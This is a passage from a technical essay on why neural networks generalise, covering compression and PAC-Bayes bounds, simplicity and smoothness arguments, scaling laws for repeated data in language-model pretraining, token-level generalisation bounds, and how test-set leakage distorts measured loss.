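Zhang and Louis make a similar criticism for the smaller datasets. As the number of training images grew, the compressed network's training error rose towards its test error, while KL(Q‖P) stayed almost constant. They conclude that the bound mostly measures the quality of the compression, not how the original network generalises. They also argue that the constant KL(Q‖P) fails to track the difficulty of learning. This objection is weaker, because a network that learns the same rule from 10,000 images as from 50,000 should have a constant description length, and the bound still improves because the length is divided by n. They also seem to have fixed the number of trainable values, which limits how much the length can grow.

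Randomising a network can also change it a lot. Göring and colleagues added small random perturbations to the weights of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The network's accuracy fell to 67%, while a nearest-neighbour rule using its last hidden layer still reached 84%. They suggest that PAC-Bayes bounds on weights are often loose because the final layer, which turns features into labels, is so sensitive. Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem limits some ways of removing the perturbation from the bound afterwards.

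### Smoothness as a form of simplicity

Belkin also thinks that a preference for simplicity explains why interpolating models predict well, but he looks for a new theory of induction. In his 2021 article, he proposes choosing the smoothest function that fits the data perfectly. He calls this a very pure form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Kernel machines follow this rule exactly, since they find the interpolating function with the smallest norm, and the kernel determines what counts as smooth.

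The proposal offers an explanation of double descent. When a class of functions is enlarged, its smoothest interpolating function is at least as smooth as before. Belkin illustrates this with networks that have one input and random hidden units. With 30 parameters, slightly more than needed to fit the data exactly, the fitted curve swings wildly between the points, but with 3,000 it looks completely smooth. He assumes that the chosen measure of smoothness suits the problem, and says there is not yet a conclusive recipe for picking the best interpolating function.

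Preferring smooth functions can lead to a different model than preferring short descriptions. The rule "predict the sign of sin(1,000,000x)" takes few bits to write down but is far from smooth. A kernel machine that fits noisy labels is the smoothest function that fits them, but describing it still takes at least n·h(q/2) bits.

Experiments provide evidence that a preference for short descriptions matters. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) trained networks on functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of the 128 seven-bit strings. The networks saw the values for half of the strings and had to predict the rest. There are 2^64 ways to complete such a function, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance.

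A network with small random starting weights is much more likely to compute a function whose table of 128 outputs compresses well. Larger starting weights weaken this preference. Mingard and colleagues compared the two kinds of network after both had reached zero training error. The network with the weaker preference predicted much worse when the true function was simple, and both did poorly when it was very complex.

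The preference for simple functions has to be very strong, because the number of functions roughly doubles with every extra bit of complexity. In the network with the weaker preference, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that training often found one. In the other network, the preference almost exactly offset the larger number of complex functions. These experiments vary the preference while keeping the data and the training error the same, so they are better evidence of a cause than a correlation between compressibility and test error is.

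### Whether simplicity explains good predictions

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the word "simplicity" obscures a shift from classes of models to individual models. Classical theory proves that a class of low capacity has a small gap between training risk and true risk. The newer accounts appeal to the simplicity of an individual model, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects this kind of simplicity with good generalisation.

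The countable-hypothesis bound looks like such a theorem. Suppose someone fixes a file format, then trains a network that takes up 1,000 bits in that format and classifies all 50,000 training photographs correctly. With 95% confidence, the network's true risk is at most about 0.014. The only assumption about the photographs is that they are independent draws from one distribution.

Sterkenburg and colleagues regard this theorem as a form of structural risk minimisation, and the proof supports that reading. At most 2^1,000 models can have files of 1,000 bits, and the bound for any one of them is the finite-class bound for a class of that size. The models don't have to be simple in any ordinary sense. Someone could design a format that gives the shortest files to a thousand random labellings of all possible photographs. The bound would hold for those labellings too, but it would be useless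 because none of them would fit the training set.

Both sides can accept all of this, but they disagree about why models with short files in ordinary formats fit real photographs. Wilson treats it as an empirical fact that real data and trained networks both favour low Kolmogorov complexity, and thinks that this fact and the bound together complete the explanation. Sterkenburg and colleagues see it as a substantive assumption that itself needs explaining. In their view, calling it Occam's razor makes it look like a general principle of method.

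They overstate the contrast with classical theory for models that do have short files. For those models, the theorem limits the gap without assuming that the world is simple, just as it does for a small class. To explain a low true risk, classical theory also has to assume that the class contains a good model, as Sterkenburg and colleagues acknowledge. Their objection is stronger for interpolated noise, where the files can't be short, and for smoothness, where theorists have proved tight bounds only in special cases such as linear regression with Gaussian inputs.

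They also point out that the length of a description depends on the language. Wilson replies that switching between programming languages changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most the length of a translation program, typically a few kilobytes, which is negligible compared with datasets of up to terabytes. But the bound depends on the number of examples, not their size in bytes. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, one extra kilobyte can raise the square-root bound by as much as 0.24, so the choice of language can decide whether the bound is useful.

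A preference for simplicity may also suit some kinds of data better than others. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite Damien Teney and colleagues, who found that the preference built into standard networks is close to ideal for classifying images but not for learning from tables of data.

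## Training loss and true loss in language models

Developers of large language models usually have so much text that they train on most of it only once. The gap between training risk and true risk is then small, so a "what you see is what you get" bound could in principle be tight. The gap grows when developers train on the same text repeatedly.

### One-pass training

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If the model gives "chocolate" probability p after "I really like", the loss on that token is −ln p. The average over all tokens is the cross-entropy loss, measured in nats per token, and its exponential is the perplexity. A loss of 2 nats is a perplexity of about 7.4, roughly the uncertainty of choosing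 between seven equally likely tokens. A model that gives equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens has a loss of ln(50,000), or about 10.8 nats.

In each training step, the software computes the model's loss on a batch of text, then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. If the batch is new, the current weights don't depend on it, so it works as a small test set. The model's average loss on the batch is then an unbiased estimate of its current true risk.

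The average loss over many batches therefore estimates the average true risk of the models produced during training. Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's to this case, in which the model keeps changing but never depends on the next document. With a million documents and a loss between 0 and 12 nats on each, the 95% margin is about 0.016 nats. The calculation has no capacity term, so the margin doesn't depend on the number of weights.

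This method would accurately estimate true risk even for the lookup table from the opening section. The table has to predict each photograph's label before storing it, so its running error is 0.5, equal to its true risk. The finished table has a training risk of 0 on the same photographs.

"Training loss" can therefore mean two things. The running loss is measured on each batch before the model learns from it, while the training risk is the finished model's loss on the text it was trained on. Training on a passage even once can lower the model's loss on it, so the training risk can be slightly below the true risk. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) describes this gap as extremely small compared with the rest of the test loss, at least when models see their text only a few times.

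The running loss is a good estimate of the true loss only if the documents arrive in random order from one distribution. If developers switch to cleaner text near the end of training, the loss may fall because the text is easier to predict. Many web passages also appear on several sites, so the running loss includes some text that the model has already trained on in another copy. This makes the running loss correct for the web as a whole but too low for newly written text.

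Like a test set, the running loss measures how well the model predicts without explaining why.

### Three parts of the test loss

Finzi and colleagues split the test loss into three parts:

- The irreducible error is the loss that would remain even if the model knew the true probabilities of the next token. It corresponds to the Bayes risk.
- The approximation gap is the training risk minus the irreducible error.
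- The generalisation gap makes up the rest.

Suppose the irreducible error is 1.7 nats, the training risk 2.0 and the true risk 2.01. The approximation gap is then 0.3 and the generalization gap 0.01, so almost all of the excess risk comes from the approximation gap. For an interpolating classifier whose true risk equals the Bayes risk of 0.1, the irreducible error is 0.1, the approximation gap −0.1 and the generalization gap 0.1. The approximation gap is negative because the classifier fits the noise. Text is unpredictable too, but a one-pass model doesn't fit it exactly, so Belkin's noise argument doesn't apply.

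Developers predict the test loss of one-pass models with a formula known as the Chinchilla scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. E is the irreducible error, the second term is the cost of a model that is too small, and the third is the cost of too little text. The third term isn't simply the generalisation gap. A model that has seen too little text does worse on the next training batch as well as on test text.

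For a given amount of computation, the law gives the lowest loss at about 20 tokens per weight. Finzi and colleagues point out that as models trained at this ratio grow, their generalisation gap must shrink at least as fast as their approximation gap. Otherwise the generalisation gap would eventually make up most of the excess loss, which nobody has observed.

### Repeated text

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the supply of web text grows by 3% a year, while the computation used for pretraining quadruples each year. As high-quality text runs short, developers can use the extra computation by training on the same text several times. From the second pass on, the running loss no longer estimates the true risk.

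Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text. For a model with 300 million weights and the usual settings, repeating the text first lowered the held-out loss and then raised it. Even with the best number of passes for each size, increasing the number of weights tenfold lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

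Much stronger weight decay changed this. The usual strength is 0.1, but the best value was far higher:

| Weights | Best number of passes | Best weight decay | Held-out loss on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| 300 million | 16 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 600 million | 8 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

With these settings, the loss kept falling as the models grew, towards a predicted limit of 3.43. The largest model has seven weights per token of text, 140 times the Chinchilla ratio. Kim and colleagues note that the continued fall in loss agrees with theory for linear regression, where well-chosen regularisation removes the double descent peak.

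Averaging the output scores of several models trained from different random starts gave a lower loss. With 300 million weights per model, the loss was predicted to approach 3.34 as more models were averaged. Training each model for more passes over the data with less weight decay lowered this limit to 3.27, although it probably made each model overfit more. So settings that are bad for a single model can be good for an average, perhaps because the models learn different features of the text.

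Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured the cost of repetition more systematically. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion weights on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens, for up to 16 passes. Their simplest formula treats repeated text as new in the Chinchilla law and adds a penalty:

P · R · N/U

where U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and P is a fitted constant. Doubling the model, doubling the repeats or halving the text each doubles the penalty. More detailed versions fit better and have the penalty growing even faster with repetition. It isn't the generalisation gap itself, because it compares the held-out loss with what the same amount of new text would have given.

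An earlier law by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues lets the value of repeated text fade to zero but never become negative. To compare the laws, Lovelace and colleagues trained the model that each one recommended for 500 million distinct tokens, with two different amounts of computation:

| Law | Recommended model | Perplexity | Model with twice the computation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
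| Chinchilla | 390 million weights, 8 passes | 18.95 | 700 million weights, 10 passes | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 550 million weights, 6 passes | 18.65 | 950 million weights, 7 passes | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 700 million weights, 5 passes | 18.48 | 2.2 billion weights, 3 passes | 17.73 |

Under the two older laws, doubling the computation made the predictions worse. The third law improved them by using a larger model and fewer passes, even though larger models overfit faster on repeated text. Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the penalty constant P by about 70%.

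Other changes to training can reduce overfitting. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that with repeated text the best batch size is smaller than usual, probably because the extra randomness acts as a regulariser. In Nagarajan and Kolter's MNIST experiments, small batches made the norm bounds much larger, so here those bounds would probably rise while overfitting falls. With repeated text, cutting the documents into different training sequences on each pass also helped.

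Diffusion language models learn to fill in randomly masked tokens. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) explains that these models see each passage in many corrupted forms. When text is limited and both use the same settings, they reach a lower held-out loss than ordinary models. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) finds that most of this advantage disappears when both kinds of model are trained with strong weight decay, but that random masking still adds some regularisation.

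### Fine-tuning and memorised passages

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller, specialised set of examples. If a model with 7 billion weights makes three passes over a million tokens, it has 7,000 weights per token, a thousand times the ratio in Kim and colleagues' largest model, and more than enough capacity to memorise the set. Lovelace and colleagues fitted the penalty formula to models trained from scratch, so it doesn't apply directly to fine-tuning, but the running loss becomes unreliable after the first pass for the same reason as in training from scratch.

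Small datasets also make the true risk harder to measure. With 1,000 held-out conversations and losses between 0 and 12 nats, Hoeffding's inequality gives an error margin of about 0.5 nats, although the actual error is usually much smaller.

Repeating data can still be worthwhile in specialised training. Kim and colleagues continued training a language model on mathematical text. An average of models trained on repeated passes over 4 billion tokens did better on benchmarks than a model trained in the standard way on all 73 billion.

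The average gap between training loss and true loss can be small even when a model has memorised some passages. Suppose a model has memorised 1% of its training text and has almost no loss on it, while similar new passages would have a loss of 2 nats. The memorised passages add only about 0.02 nats to the gap, so a gap of that size is little help in judging whether the model will reproduce private documents.

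In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) tried to separate memorisation from more general learning by compressing models. As the models got smaller, their recall of memorised facts declined faster than their ability to recognise structured patterns. This fits the earlier calculation for noisy labels, which take many bits to store because no short rule predicts them.

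### Bounds for language models

The first non-vacuous bounds for large language models, from 2023, came from the compression approach, with each document counted as one example. Finzi and colleagues note that modern models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents, so the compression had to be extreme. The compressed models produced ungrammatical text.

Lotfi and colleagues instead count each token as an example. Tokens in a document depend on each other, but Azuma's inequality allows for this. Using a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, Lotfi and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion weights. They compressed the models only by rounding each weight to between 2 and 4 bits, and the rounded models still write good text. With 2 bits per weight and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the capacity term for the 70-billion-weight model is at least about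 3 bits per token, compared with a loss of 15 bits for guessing uniformly at random.

Finzi and colleagues improved the formula. Let C be the size of the rounded model in nats, divided by the number of training tokens. With b bits per weight, it is approximately

C = (N/D) · b · ln 2

With high probability, the true risk of a rounded and smoothed version of the model exceeds the training risk of the original by at most the sum of four terms. The example has a vocabulary V of 50,000 tokens, 20 training tokens per weight and 3 bits per weight, so C is about 1/9.

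| Term | Formula | Example, in nats per token | Effect of scale at fixed b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of complexity | C · ln V | 1.22 | None |
| Smoothing | √(2C) | 0.47 | None |
| Rounding | Training loss after rounding minus loss before | 0.10 | Falls |
| Loss variation | Σ · √C | 0.03 | Falls |

Σ measures how far the loss on each token departs from the value expected from the model's own probabilities. The number of weights per token, the variation in the loss and the harm from rounding are therefore the three properties that matter.

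The four terms add up to about 1.8 nats. Adding the training loss of about 2 nats gives a bound of 3.8 nats on the true risk, a perplexity of about 45. That is far better than guessing but much worse than the training perplexity of 7.4. The older formula, which contains √(C/2) instead of C, would give at least 2.6 nats for the complexity term alone.

The bound has the WYSIWYG form, and most of its value comes from the measured training loss rather than the capacity term. The capacity term is still much larger than the actual gap between training loss and true loss, which is close to zero.

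### Why the bound covers a different model

Rounding keeps the description short. At 32 bits per weight, C would be about 1.1 and the first term alone would be about 12 nats, more than the loss from guessing.

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the proof must smooth the model's predictions by mixing its probabilities with a small share α of random guessing. In the example, α is about 0.1, which limits the loss on any token to about 13 nats. About one in ten tokens generated by the smoothed model would be random, so nobody would use the model. Finzi and colleagues suspect that a better proof could lessen this problem.

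The bound also covers only the "tokenwise" risk. This keeps every context in the training data and redraws only the next token:

average over k of E[−ln p(next token | first k − 1 tokens)]

The ordinary true risk would redraw the contexts too. The difference matters most when the context almost determines the next token. After the first half of a line from a famous poem, a redrawn token is nearly always the original one, so a model that has memorised the poem does well on tokenwise risk but could do badly on a new poem.

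Lotfi and colleagues reply that many contexts allow a wide range of next tokens, so a model can't do well just by memorising one continuation of each. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, an approximation of the tokenwise risk was 99% correlated with perplexity on other datasets. This is good evidence that tokenwise risk is a useful measure for ordinary models, but it doesn't make the bound a guarantee for new contexts. Finzi and colleagues accept that this step needs more explanation, and add that low loss on natural text doesn't guarantee that the model generates good text.

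### What the bound shows about scale

Finzi and colleagues tested their bound on Pythia, a family of models that range from 70 million to 12 billion weights and have public training data and intermediate versions. They picked versions trained on about 20 tokens per weight and rounded the weights to 4 bits. They left out the largest model because rounding damaged it too much.

The bound on the true risk improved as the models grew, partly because the training loss fell. For a model with N weights, the loss variation followed the curve 0.27 + 8,337·N^−0.54, which falls from about 0.75 at 70 million weights to 0.31 at 7 billion and never goes below 0.27. The worked example assumes 0.1, but using 0.3 instead would add only about 0.07 nats. The two largest terms didn't shrink, so at a fixed number of bits the evidence that larger models have smaller gaps comes from two minor terms.

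A second argument gives a stronger result. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes each token with the current model, and then both train on that token, so their models stay identical. The message length is the sum of the running losses. Subtracting the finished model's total loss on the same text from this length gives an approximate upper limit on the information in its weights. If the running loss averages 2.2 nats and the finished model's loss averages 2.0, C is at most about 0.2, however many weights the model has.

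For the Pythia models, this limit grew roughly as the square root of the number of weights. C would therefore shrink with scale, but at the sizes tested the resulting bounds were worse than those from rounding. Finzi and colleagues expect the new limit to fall below the one from rounding at around 20 to 30 billion weights. Even then, halving the bound on the gap would take about 40 times as much text.

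This argument relies on the training curve, which shows that the model quickly learned to predict new batches. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the argument doesn't explain why the curve has that shape.

In the rounding version of the bound, the number of tokens per weight matters more than model size. Kim and colleagues note that developers often train smaller models on about 2,000 tokens per weight to make them cheaper to use. At that ratio, C is about 0.001 and, with the other quantities unchanged, the four terms add up to only 0.16 nats, mostly from rounding. Kim and colleagues' largest model has seven weights per token, so C is about 15 and the bound is vacuous, although strong weight decay let that model predict better than smaller ones. A useful bound for this model would require showing that its weights compress to far less than 3 bits each.

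### Measuring true loss on private text

Developers still estimate the true risk from held-out text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes using the loss of pretrained models as a shared measure of progress and publishes OpenAI's own figures. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyse these figures for the evaluation organisation METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same held-out part of OpenAI's private code. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. The annual decline in perplexity rose from about 2% to 14%.

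These figures estimate the true risk only on code. Subtracting the training loss from them wouldn't give the generalisation gap, because code can be easier or harder to predict than the mixture of text used in training.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, cautions that the figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. Suppose a passage has 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 1 nat. If a new method splits it into 900 tokens and the model gives the whole passage the same probability, the loss rises to 1.11 nats per token, although the predictions are no worse. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead of tokens avoids this problem.

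Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sudden change is a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits the held-out set is small. An unusually easy set would lower all 13 losses together, so it probably wouldn't produce the change by itself. Mowshowitz doubts that the change is an artefact.

Low pretraining loss isn't the same as high ability. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses on OpenAI's chart, although they are almost three years apart. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) adds Anthropic's loss curve and points out that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and act as assistants.

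Private text is valuable because public test text often ends up in training data. The model then depends on the test set, and Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies. If a fraction c of the test text has leaked, the measured loss is

(1 − c) · (loss on unseen text) + c · (loss on leaked text)

If a model's loss is 1 nat on unseen text and almost zero on memorised text, a leak of 2.2% of the test set into the training data lowers the measured test loss by about 0.022 nats. That is as much as a year of progress on OpenAI's chart before 2026. A larger test set doesn't reduce this error if the same fraction has leaked. Leaks can also distort comparisons between models, because one model may have memorised more of the leaked text than another.

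Leaks also affect tests of problem solving. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gave training leakage and flawed tests as reasons for abandoning a widely used public set of programming tasks. Text written after a model's training data were collected can't have leaked into that data, unless it copies older text. But it may cover new events and subjects, so a higher loss on it can reflect a change in the distribution as well as a generalisation gap.
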